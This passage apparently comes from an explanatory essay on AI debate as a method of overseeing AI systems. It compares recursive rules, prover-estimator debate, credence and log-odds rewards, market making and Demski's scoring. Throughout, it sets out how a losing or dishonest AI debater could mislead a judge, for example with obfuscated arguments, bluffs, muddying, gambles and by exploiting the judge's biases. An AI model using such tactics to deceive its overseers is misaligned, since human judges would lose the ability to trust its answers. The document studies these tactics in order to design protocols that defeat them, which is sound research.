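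Christiano's norm would give the win to the debater who showed its halves. He also recommended treating the two sides symmetrically, so that the judge has no reason to trust one in advance. Demski thought that letting one debater answer first, without telling the judge which one, would mostly solve his problem, provided that the debaters couldn't prove to the judge who had gone first. The norm can still require the judge to reward an answer that the judge privately thinks is wrong. Christiano expected this conflict to disappear once debate was working and judges knew that it was, because the better-defended answer would then also be more likely to be right.

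OpenAI's recursive rules, set out in *Writeup*, require debaters to justify their claims. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters altogether, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. This continues until no contested objections remain or the debate reaches its round limit. The judge then decides the last small dispute, and whoever wins it wins the entire debate. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater loses if there is good evidence that they lied.

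These rules were a response to debaters who dodged questions. Bob can't return to his strongest point if the rules have narrowed the debate to his weakest one. But the rules don't automatically deal with unverifiable claims. If the last dispute is whether Bob's cousin really got the passport in four days, the entire debate depends on something the judge can't check, which gives Bob a better chance of winning than the debate he was losing. Alice does better to object that Bob has given no reason to believe the story, because the judge can see whether that is true.

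A losing debater could also stall by raising the same question whenever it had control of the debate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a later version of the rules in which a debater gives up a little of its score to choose the next dispute. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends. Under this rule, stalling lowers a debater's score even if it has already lost the argument.

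### Flaws that neither debater can find

The same update reported that the new rules didn't stop obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has a defeater, which is to point out a flawed step, but the honest debater can't find that step. Shah's second assumption therefore fails.

According to Barnes and Christiano, the dishonest argument works only if a few flaws are enough to make it invalid, it is too large to search, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. There must also be honest arguments that look the same to the judge. These are correct, but they are so long and so dependent on every step that a few flaws would ruin them. A dishonest opponent can claim that such flaws exist without being able to say where. Finally, the honest debater must have no way to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found.

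In their simplest illustration, the debaters argue over whether a 2,048-bit number, chosen to be too hard to factor, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows it does, and supports the test with a two-step proof. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater then claims that one of the proof's two steps must likewise be wrong, though it isn't clear which.

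Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, so someone would have found a mistake in it by now. They were more worried by their physics questions, where the honest debater couldn't give this explanation. They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and the honest arguments were no tidier. One already had more than twenty claims when the debaters had followed only one branch to the bottom. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side at the bottom, which Barnes and Christiano considered too much to ask.

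They also gave a recipe in which the debater starts with a false answer F, chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way with another uncertain statement, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and the debater doesn't need to know which one.

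The arithmetic is easier with a slightly more generous example. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, 10 of which contain hidden flaws, and the honest debater can challenge one step. A random challenge finds a flaw 1 percent of the time. If the judge began by thinking it equally likely that the argument was sound or had 10 flaws, seeing one step pass would raise the probability that it was sound from 50 percent to about 50.3 percent. After ten steps it would be about 52.5 percent. The honest debater would have to check 67 steps for an even chance of finding a flaw, and about 260 for a 95 percent chance. (An AI system could of course read all 1,000. With a million steps and the same 10 flaws, a random challenge would succeed once in 100,000 attempts.)

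A losing debater can exploit the difficulty of locating flaws in a long argument in two ways. If Bob has the wrong answer, he can build a long argument whose flaws are hard to locate. Or, if Alice has given a long but sound argument, he can claim that it contains about ten flaws that he can't locate. Every step anyone checks will be right, but that would usually happen even if his claim were true. His gain depends on how the judge rules when nobody has shown a flaw. Conceding would get him 0, and the two debaters' rewards add up to 1, so he gains from any ruling that gives Alice less than 1.

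| When nobody shows a flaw, the judge | Bob's average reward for building a flawed argument | Bob's average reward for alleging flaws in a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| accepts the argument | 0.99 | 0 |
| rejects the argument | 0 | 1 |
| splits the reward equally | 0.495 | 0.5 |

OpenAI's rule of accepting any unrefuted argument favoured the builder, while a suspicious judge favours the accuser. Shah suggested letting the judge say "I don't know" and split the reward, which gives Bob about half whichever tactic he uses.

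No other split does better. Suppose the judge gives a share s of the reward to whoever made the argument. Building then earns Bob 0.99 × s and alleging flaws earns him 1 − s. Lowering one raises the other, so if Bob can choose between them, he can always get at least 0.497. Unlike the bluffs in the previous section, this works even if the judge reasons without mistakes.

Bob can't always choose, though. If Alice has a short argument, any flaw in it would be easy to find, and the judge can accept short arguments and reject long ones. More checking also helps. If the debate could cover 260 steps, a judge who accepted whatever survived would give the builder about 0.05 and the accuser nothing. An argument that fails only if it has many flaws is safer too. If it took 300 bad steps out of 1,000 to overturn the conclusion, ten random checks would find one about 97 percent of the time. Barnes and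 Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are small or robust, but they believed that many important decisions don't rest on such arguments. An expert may know something from long experience and be unable to break it into steps a layperson can follow, except at enormous length.

One solution is to write out the whole argument instead of narrowing it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which the first debater writes every step in a form that a person could judge. The second debater reads all of it and points to one bad step, and the judge checks only that step. Nobody has to search for a flaw hidden beneath the text. The drawback is that the complete argument may be far longer than the reasoning the AI system used, perhaps too long to write.

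The same article suggests a way to test for obfuscation within recursive debate. When Alice breaks a problem into parts, Bob may ask her to solve similar problems that he has constructed so that he already knows the answers. If she can't solve them, she probably can't solve the parts she is relying on either. This would supply what Barnes and Christiano said was missing, a way to show the judge that a debater would know of a flaw if there was one. The test works only for some kinds of problem, because Bob can't always build in an answer.

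### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving, Georgios Piliouras and three colleagues offer a different solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, rather than find the flaw. Below, Alice is the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator, whichever of them is honest.

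1. Alice gives a yes-or-no answer, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The rules work out what those probabilities imply for the original claim and compare the result with what Bob said before. If it differs in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
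5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong. It becomes the new claim, and they return to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a human judge decides the claim directly, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that decision.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's opening probability.

Suppose Alice builds the flawed 1,000-step argument in a game simplified to one round. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99 percent likely to be true. These claims are consistent, because he expects ten of the steps to be flawed. Alice picks a step and says 99 percent is too low. She is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time. The other time, the step is flawed and she loses 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" instead reverses the gains and losses, and the average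 is still zero. Alice therefore has nothing to gain from building the argument, even though Bob never found a flaw.

The paper proves that Bob can do this in general, with a limited amount of computation beyond what Alice uses. The computation he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round. It includes a factor that is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to break claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

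Now suppose Alice's argument is sound and Bob is losing. Bob uses the accuser's tactic again, giving the same probabilities as before, 99 percent for each step and zero for the conclusion. Alice can pick any step and correctly say that 99 percent is too low, but she gains only 0.01. Bob therefore loses almost nothing by lying completely about the conclusion.

To prevent this, the protocol needs a stability assumption. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000, because a thousand separate risks of one in a thousand can add up to certainty. By contrast, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that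 conclusion, so ρ is 4. To deny it outright, Bob has to misstate the probability of at least one study's finding by 0.25 or more, and Alice can point to that study. If he delays his error to a later level, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, which is enough to make up for everything Alice lost earlier.

An honest Alice comes out ahead whatever Bob does if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim she raises. Without stability, Bob can still limit a dishonest Alice to almost no payoff, but he can do the same to an honest one. The protocol therefore behaves like the judge who rejects whatever nobody can check, except when the argument is stable. A losing estimator still wins by alleging hidden flaws in a true but fragile argument. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

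Stability also determines how many debates training requires. In ordinary recursive debate with five levels and ten subclaims per level, an opponent who challenges at random needs on the order of 100,000 debates to catch one flaw. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 1,000 before the rewards separate honest from dishonest answers.

The dispute is now about how many true answers have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that an answer has a stable argument whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support it. They leave open how often this happens and whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent. Beth Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of the problem. The protocol excludes any argument in which errors accumulate,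 including a proof that needs every step, and she didn't think it solved her original examples. She had always thought it easy to stop obfuscation by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but difficult to do so without also ignoring honest arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and leave claims about uncertain evidence to the protocol. This would make some of the fragile arguments usable, but not those of Barnes's physicists. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes another protocol, likewise describes the earlier result as limited to problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

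Two other assumptions matter to a losing debater. The first is that the debaters have similar abilities. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol is meant for two copies of the same model or similar models, and that a much stronger Alice could win with arguments Bob couldn't handle. The second is that the human judge is right at the last level, at least on the whole. Another commenter described a judge who always finds pessimistic claims improbable. Alice could choose subclaims on which this judge's opinions contradict each other, and Bob would lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big problem. Prover-estimator debate removes much of the reward for hiding flaws, but a debater can still gain from a predictable mistake by the judge.

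### An attempt to train models on the protocol

The guarantees describe what happens if both models find good strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to get language models to learn such strategies. A prover and an estimator, both initially copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's rulings. The prover trained after every fifth batch, by reinforcement learning, with rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

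Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level even though it was given the passage.

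Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The results don't show this, because the prover barely changed and so can't have learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and not just from the models' size. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rulings among the study's limitations, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Its models were tiny by the standards of 2026. The estimator also learned from direct feedback on its probabilities instead of the zero-sum reward in the theory, so this was only a partial test of the original game.

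The experiment also didn't test whether obfuscation benefits the prover. Guan and Hou built no arguments with hidden flaws and didn't measure whether the prover was producing any. They found that small models can learn almost nothing from a protocol that rewards honesty at equilibrium. They propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then having the two models compete. They would add deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws only once both models were learning steadily.

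## Paying debaters the judge's credence instead of a win

Prover-estimator debate changes what the debaters do. A simpler proposal keeps the debate the same but rewards each debater according to the judge's credence in their side. When the reward depends only on whether that credence passes a threshold, Bob loses nothing by gambling once he is behind. Under the proposal, a failed gamble can lower his reward even then.

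### The Anthropic and NYU proposal

Bowman described this reward as part of a research agenda shared by Anthropic and New York University. Two AI debaters defend assigned answers to a two-choice question, and the judge then states a confidence in one of the answers. Each debater's reward is the judge's credence in its answer minus one half, so if the judge gives A's answer 75 percent, debater A earns 0.25 and debater B earns −0.25. At 51 percent they would earn 0.01 and −0.01, whereas a threshold verdict would give A the whole win.

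The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* lists the agenda's other features. The debate has no prescribed structure, and the judge weighs the entire transcript instead of one disputed claim. The judge and the debaters train at the same time, on questions whose answers the experimenters know. A debate can also end undecided, in which case a credence reward simply gives each side half.

### Why spreading the judge's beliefs stops paying

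The best argument for the proposal comes from economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor facing a judge who knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation in advance and has to report whatever it finds. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to the conviction of 30 percent of defendants. He gets more convictions with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. This incriminates 60 percent of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

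A losing debater can do the same. Take 100 debates in which the judge starts out giving Bob a credence of 0.2, and let ties go to Bob. He is right in 20 of them and wrong in 80. Bob makes a certain persuasive argument in all 20 debates where he is right and in 20 of those where he is wrong. When the judge hears it, the credence rises to 0.5, because Bob is right half the time he uses it. When the judge doesn't hear it, the credence falls to 0. Bob wins 40 debates out of 100, and he would have won none by saying nothing. (If ties went to Alice, he would have to bluff slightly less often and would win slightly fewer.)

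Bob can't do better than 40 percent against a judge who reasons correctly, because such a judge's final beliefs must average to the starting one. Here 40 percent of the debates end at 0.5 and 60 percent at 0, which averages 0.2. The same constraint means that a credence reward gives Bob 0.2 on average whatever he does, whether he uses the scheme above, always reveals the truth or reveals nothing.

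Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general result that a speaker can't gain by informing the judge if the speaker's payoff is a concave function of the judge's belief, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. A payoff equal to the judge's credence meets this condition because its graph is a straight line, but a win awarded at a threshold of 0.5 does not. With that threshold, a speaker who starts below 0.5 can win with a probability of up to twice the judge's starting credence, which is 90 percent from 0.45 but only 10 percent from 0.05.

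The average of 0.2 covers debates in which Bob is right and debates in which he is wrong. If he already knows he is wrong, he does better by telling the judge nothing useful, which would get him 0.2, than by revealing the truth, which would get him 0. This is why confusing the judge could benefit a debater in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, where the reward was already linear.

### What a frozen judge doesn't know

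The calculation assumes that the judge knows Bob's strategy, including how often he bluffs, and that Bob commits to this strategy and can't decide to bluff every time he finds himself in the wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so 40 percent remains the ceiling even without commitment. They also find that the speaker can keep some results private without changing the outcome, if the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the speaker reports. A trained model is also committed in a sense, since its weights don't change during a debate.

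The bigger problem is that a frozen judge never learns how often the debaters bluff. If Bob starts making his persuasive argument in all 100 debates, the judge gives him a credence of 0.5 every time, although he is right in only 20. His average reward rises from 0.4 to 1 under a threshold verdict, and from 0.2 to 0.5 under a credence reward. The credence reward therefore still encourages bluffing, though less than the threshold verdict does. A judge that kept learning would find that the argument no longer indicated whether Bob was right, and its credence would return to 0.2.

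Training the judge alongside the debaters, as the agenda proposes, would supply this knowledge on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers are unknown. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* suggests imitating this situation by moving the debaters to a new kind of task and continuing to train them there while the judge stays frozen. This is a sensible test, but the persuasion argument doesn't cover the case it examines.

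### What an informed opponent changes

So far only Bob has been talking. If Alice can prove whenever he is wrong, she exposes the 20 bluffs and he wins only the 20 debates in which he is right. She can't push him lower if he can prove his answer in those 20. The threshold verdict then gives Bob 0.2 on average, the same as the credence reward, so switching to that reward gains nothing.

An opponent who catches only some of the bluffs may not reduce the number of debates Bob wins. If Alice exposes half of them, Bob can bluff in 40 debates instead of 20. The 20 bluffs she misses still bring the judge to 0.5, and he wins 40 debates as before. She has to catch more than three quarters of his bluffs before he runs out of debates to bluff in. If she catches 90 percent, he bluffs in all 80, gets away with 8 and wins 28 debates in total. If the judge knows these rates, a credence reward would still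 give him 0.2 per debate on average. The credence reward is therefore most useful where the opponent is good, but not good enough to stop Bob gaining from bluffs, which probably describes most real debates.

Rewarding debaters with the judge's credence removes the reason to gamble, but it also removes a reason to inform the judge. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied rivals who each choose what evidence to produce. They proved that every equilibrium reveals the whole truth if and only if the payoffs are "globally nonlinear". With only two possible answers, it is enough that one of the rivals cares what the judge learns. Debaters care under a threshold verdict because whoever is about to lose can gain by revealing more. Under a credence reward, each side's average reward is the same whatever the judge learns, so a debate in which nobody reveals anything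 can also be an equilibrium.

This objection is weaker once the debaters know the answer. If Alice knows she is right and the judge's credence in her answer is 0.8, she can earn another 0.2 under a credence reward by proving it. But Bob, who knows he is wrong, has an equal reason to stop her.

### Two moves under three rewards

The choice of reward affects some desperate tactics in opposite ways. One tactic is a gamble in which Bob gives up a guaranteed credence of 0.30 for even odds of 0.02 and 0.58, which still average 0.30. Another is muddying the debate so that a judge who would have given him 0.10 gives him 0.40. The log-odds reward, which the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used in its experiments, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of Bob's credence to Alice's.

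| Reward | Gamble: 0.30 becomes 0.02 or 0.58 | Muddying: 0.10 becomes 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | from 0 to 0.5 | stays at 0 |
| Credence | stays at 0.30 | from 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Log-odds | from −0.85 to −1.78 | from −2.20 to −0.41 |

A threshold verdict rewards a losing debater for gambling on a bold claim, but not for muddying that stops short of the midpoint. A credence reward does the reverse, so whether it is an improvement depends on which tactic the losing debater has available. Bob may have no bold claim that could win but many ways to make the judge slightly less sure, such as vague answers and repeated objections, and a credence reward gives him something for each of them. It also makes these tactics easier to learn. Under a threshold, moving the judge from 0.10 to 0.15 doesn't change a model's reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. A credence reward also helps an honest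 debater who is losing, because a partly successful explanation earns something.

The log-odds reward discourages the gamble in the table, since a fall to 0.02 lowers the reward far more than a rise to 0.58 raises it, but it doesn't discourage all gambles. If Bob can exchange his 0.30 for a 14 in 15 chance of 0.25 and a 1 in 15 chance of 0.9999, his average credence stays the same but his average log-odds reward rises from −0.85 to −0.41. A losing debater under this reward should therefore look for arguments with a small chance of leaving the judge almost certain he is right. He should also work hardest on judges who are already nearly certain, because moving a judge from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the reward about as much as moving one from 0.33 to 0.50.

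The base-2 logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues gave their debaters has another side effect. When the judge's credence in Bob rises from 0.10 to 0.50, Bob gains 2.32 points and Alice loses only 0.85, and their combined score is highest when the judge is evenly split. That may not matter between human rivals, but two copies of the same model could in principle learn to take advantage of it.

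In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared several of these rewards. They had a model write two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, and trained it towards the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The model trained on log-odds won 42 percent of its debates against a model trained on the credence itself, and the model trained on the logarithm of the credence won 41 percent. A fourth model, whose training ignored how much better one speech was than the other, lost to both of the models trained on logarithms.

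This fourth version still ranked a speech that got 0.40 above one that got 0.10, although both would have lost the debate, so it wasn't a threshold verdict. The comparison also measured how persuasive the models became, not how they behaved when losing. It shows that credence rewards train stronger debaters, which is a practical reason to prefer them, but it doesn't test whether they reduce gambling.

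### Drawing lots and counting votes

Developers could keep a single winner and still get the benefits of a credence reward. If the judge gives Bob 0.45, they can draw the winner at random and give Bob a 45 percent chance. His expected reward is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0, which is 0.45. Since reinforcement learning favours whatever earns more on average, the lottery and the credence reward favour the same strategies, but the lottery is noisier, so training would need more debates. A loser's temptation to gamble therefore comes from the sudden jump in reward at a credence of one half, rather than from the winner taking everything.

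Kenton and colleagues rewarded debaters by vote share. This amounts to repeating this lottery eight times only if each vote goes to Bob with a probability equal to the judge's credence. That can happen when an AI judge names the winner immediately, because it then picks each name with the probability the model assigns to it. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge on human verdicts and used this probability as its confidence.

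A judge that reasons first and then votes for the likelier side is different, because its votes disagree only if its credence crosses one half between runs. Suppose the judge's log-odds vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. If its typical credence in Bob's side is 0.30, Bob gets about 4.5 percent of the votes. At 0.58 he gets about 74 percent, and at 0.02 practically none. The gamble in the table raises his average reward from 0.045 to 0.37. Rewarding Bob by vote share therefore restores most of the incentive to gamble that a credence reward removes, and would restore more with a more consistent judge.

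### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a related scheme that rewards a model for changing the judge's mind. One model predicts how likely the judge is to accept a claim after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to make the judge's opinion differ as much as possible from that prediction. The first model reads the argument and predicts again, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

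The prediction acts as a market price, and the adversary as a trader who can influence the outcome being traded. Suppose a share costs $0.20 and pays $1 if the judge accepts the claim. The trader buys five shares for $1, then makes an argument that raises the probability to 0.60, so the shares are worth $3. The profit grows with the size of the change. A trader who expects to lower the probability can bet on "no" instead.

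Market making gives no one a side to defend, so it has no losing debater. An adversary gets no reward for merely keeping the judge undecided, whereas under a credence reward, a debater with a hopeless case can get half the reward for a win that way. But market making rewards movement in both directions. If Bob raises the judge's credence from 0.2 to 0.8 and it then falls back to 0.2, a credence reward gives him only 0.2. In market making, an adversary that causes both changes can be rewarded for each, so it might mislead the judge to get a second reward for the correction.

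Hubinger requires the adversary to be myopic, meaning it cares only about its reward for the current step. Otherwise, it could earn more by releasing information in tiny pieces. Paul Christiano had rejected an earlier proposal by Katja Grace, to reward a liar whenever their information changes your mind, because it created the same incentive. A myopic adversary could still lie, but Hubinger hopes the predictor will learn to expect that each lie will be exposed, so that lying no longer changes its prediction.

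Rohin Shah doubted that this process would converge, because once the predictor is right, the adversary has an incentive to find an argument that makes it wrong. In his example, the adversary shows the judge two numbers from a list of a hundred, 20 and 30, claims to have picked them at random and concludes that the total is about 2,500. They are actually among the largest, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that some further argument should undo the deception. Shah answered that this helps only if all the arguments fit into the transcript. Debate doesn't require this, because the judge sees only one path through a much larger tree of arguments. Shah estimated that if the judge can add only two numbers at a time, a market-making transcript would need to be about as long as the list, while the length of a debate would grow only with the number of times the list can be halved. Hubinger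 thought the adversary could shorten the transcript by citing the predictor's answers to other questions, but Shah doubted that training would still work if the judge trusted answers it couldn't check.

Michael and colleagues think that if a judge model learns to anticipate its own final judgment, paying debaters for each change in its opinion may be roughly equivalent to market making. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to groups of language models that trade on the probability of a claim. It allows for agents that can't see past information, to prevent long-term manipulation.

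### Judges who stay at 50 percent

Bowman combines the credence reward with a norm that judges should settle a debate only when one side has given them a fully satisfactory reason to believe its answer. A judge who thinks that A was clearer and more cooperative, and answered all of B's points, may still say 50-50 because A's case has a gap. Bowman accepts that many debates will end undecided, as long as the ones that are settled reach the right answer. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* calls undecided debates "graceful failures", which are meant as a defence against obfuscated arguments because judges don't have to choose between two unclear cases.

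An undecided debate does little harm to people who want an answer, because they know not to rely on it, but it gives a losing debater half the reward of a win. Suppose Alice can raise the judge's credence in her side to 0.98 by completing her case. Bob gets 0.02 if she succeeds and 0.50 if he stops her. Even if his attempts work only one time in ten, they raise his average reward from 0.02 to about 0.07. Alice has an equally strong reason to make her case hard to spoil, but the standard her case must meet favours Bob. Bowman expects that a successful case will often be close to a proof, and it is easier to leave one gap in a proof than to close them all.

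A judge who follows this norm also isn't stating a credence. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a rule under which judges expect to do best by reporting their true credence. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who is 80 percent sure of Alice expects a score of −0.72 from saying 80 percent and −1 from saying 50 percent, and so has no reason to adopt Bowman's norm. If the judge adopts it anyway, the stated credences no longer average out to the starting one, and the argument from Bayesian persuasion no longer applies.

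The threshold comes back in a different place if the judge reports 50 percent whenever the judge's real belief that Bob is right is between 0.05 and 0.95, and reports the real belief otherwise. At 0.04, Bob gets 0.04. If he can spread the judge's belief between 0 and 0.05, it reaches 0.05 four times in five and earns him 0.50 each time, so his average reward rises to 0.40. A debater whose case looks almost hopeless therefore has the strongest reason to gamble. In the middle of the range, the norm does what its designers would want. At a real belief of 0.30, Bob already gets 0.50, and the gamble in the table would reduce that to 0.26.

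In the fallback that Michael and colleagues describe for confusing debates, the judge rules only when one side has supplied positive proof. They acknowledge that this gives up a feature of the 2018 proposal, which treats a debater's failure to refute an argument as evidence that the argument is sound. Under that proposal, Bob has to find a flaw or lose. If the judge waits for proof, Bob only has to keep the question unresolved.

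### Judges whose credences are off

Stated credences can be wrong even without any special norm. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before they trained it as a judge, gave overconfident probabilities that clustered near the extremes. Overconfidence weakens a credence reward because the more overconfident the judge is, the closer the reward comes to a threshold verdict. If the judge's stated log-odds are three times what the evidence warrants, a warranted credence of 0.30 becomes a stated 0.07, and a warranted 0.58 becomes 0.72. The gamble from the table then raises Bob's average reward from 0.07 to 0.36.

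Underconfidence has the opposite effect. If the judge states half the warranted log-odds, Bob gets 0.40 without gambling and 0.33 on average if he gambles. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, human judges tended to be underconfident below 90 percent and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95 percent confident, they were right only 88 percent of the time. The losing side therefore got a credence of 0.05 or less in those cases, although its answer was right in 12 percent of them. Debaters in that position had too little to lose by gambling, and they are the most likely to be desperate.

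Debate may improve calibration. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or advice from a single AI consultant. Debate brought their confidence closer to their accuracy and reduced overconfidence among judges who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. But a judge's calibration depends on which debaters the judge has heard. If debaters who wrote long arguments have been right 60 percent of the time and those who wrote short ones 40 percent, a judge who looks only at length and answers 0.6 or 0.4 is perfectly calibrated. Bob, who is wrong, can then raise his reward from 0.4 to 0.6 by writing more. Once every losing debater has learned to do this, the judge is no longer calibrated, and a frozen judge can't adjust.

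After Bowman's talk, an audience member asked whether the equilibrium of debate might be to exploit blind spots in human judgment. Bowman said the worry was real. He expected careful judges to learn to resist any fallacy that people pointed out to them often enough, but said that if some vulnerabilities were too deep for that, "none of this works". Changing the reward can't solve this problem, because a debater who can reliably trick the judge into believing a wrong answer benefits whether the reward depends on a threshold, the judge's credence or its log-odds.

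## Making it worthwhile to concede

When debaters are rewarded for winning or according to the judge's credence, conceding gives Bob about the lowest possible payoff, so almost any bluff is worth trying. Another remedy is to make a failed bluff score lower than a concession. Demski proposed a scoring rule that does this in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, but the rewards are then no longer zero-sum.

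### Demski's scoring

One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge scores only the newest contribution, assuming that nobody will defeat it. If a reply seems to decisively defeat the previous argument, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or giving an unconvincing reply scores 0. The debate stops when nobody has more to say, or at random with some probability after each turn.

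In Demski's example, someone who has found $100 asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second AI objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. Now the first AI gains 1, the second loses 2, and the second concedes. Both finish on −1. If the second AI had conceded at the start, both would have finished on 0.

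With a running total, unlike a single verdict at the end, each new lie puts more points at risk, whatever has happened before.

Under Demski's scoring, both debaters are supposed to be honest, which Demski saw as another advantage. If developers had a tool that detected deceptive reasoning inside a model, they could penalize it on both sides. In a zero-sum debate where Alice has taken the right answer, Bob is supposed to look for a plausible lie, so punishing all lying would prevent him from learning his role.

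### Why a refutation has to cost more than one point

Suppose Bob tells a lie that convinces the judge, and the debate ends right afterwards with probability p. If it continues, Alice always refutes him and he concedes. With a penalty of 1, he gains 1 point and then loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so the lie is worth 1 − (1 − p) = p on average. That is more than the 0 he would get by conceding instead of lying, however small p is. With a penalty of 2, the lie is worth 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. If p is 10 percent, for example, Bob gains 0.1 points on average from the lie with a penalty of 1, and loses 0.8 with a penalty of 2.

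At a 10 percent chance of ending, any penalty above about 1.11 deters a lie that Alice always refutes. Setting the penalty at 2 leaves a margin for lies she might miss. If she finds a refutation with probability r, Bob's expected gain from the lie is 1 − 2(1 − p)r, which is positive when r is below 1 / (2(1 − p)), or about 0.56 when p is 0.1. If Alice catches only half of Bob's lies, he gains 0.1 on average from each one.

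A larger penalty would deter those lies too, but the same formula applies to Alice. Bob may be able to persuade the judge to reject her honest reply, and she would then lose points just as he would. The table shows what a convincing reply is worth, honest or not, when p is 0.1.

| Chance that the opponent refutes the reply, if the debate continues | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
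| 10 percent | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 50 percent | 0.55 | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| 90 percent | 0.19 | −0.62 | −3.05 |

The scoring therefore favours whichever debater is harder to refute. With a penalty of 2, it works as intended if Alice can refute more than 56 percent of Bob's lies and Bob can refute less than 56 percent of her honest replies. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers both thresholds to 22 percent. Demski said more loosely that lying must be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. He recognized that some lies are much easier than others, so a general argument for honesty would have to compare the easiest lie with the hardest honest refutation.

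### When the honest debater concedes

Rohin Shah pointed out that the first debater can exploit the penalty by opening with a lie. The second debater earns 1 point for exposing it with an honest defeater, but loses 2 if the first answers with a false defeater that convinces the judge. If the chance of this is 70 percent and p is 0.1, exposing the lie has an expected score of 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.26, so the second debater concedes and the lie stands. With a penalty of 1, the expected score would be 0.37, so the extra point that stops Bob from lying to escape a lost position also stops an honest opponent from exposing a lie.

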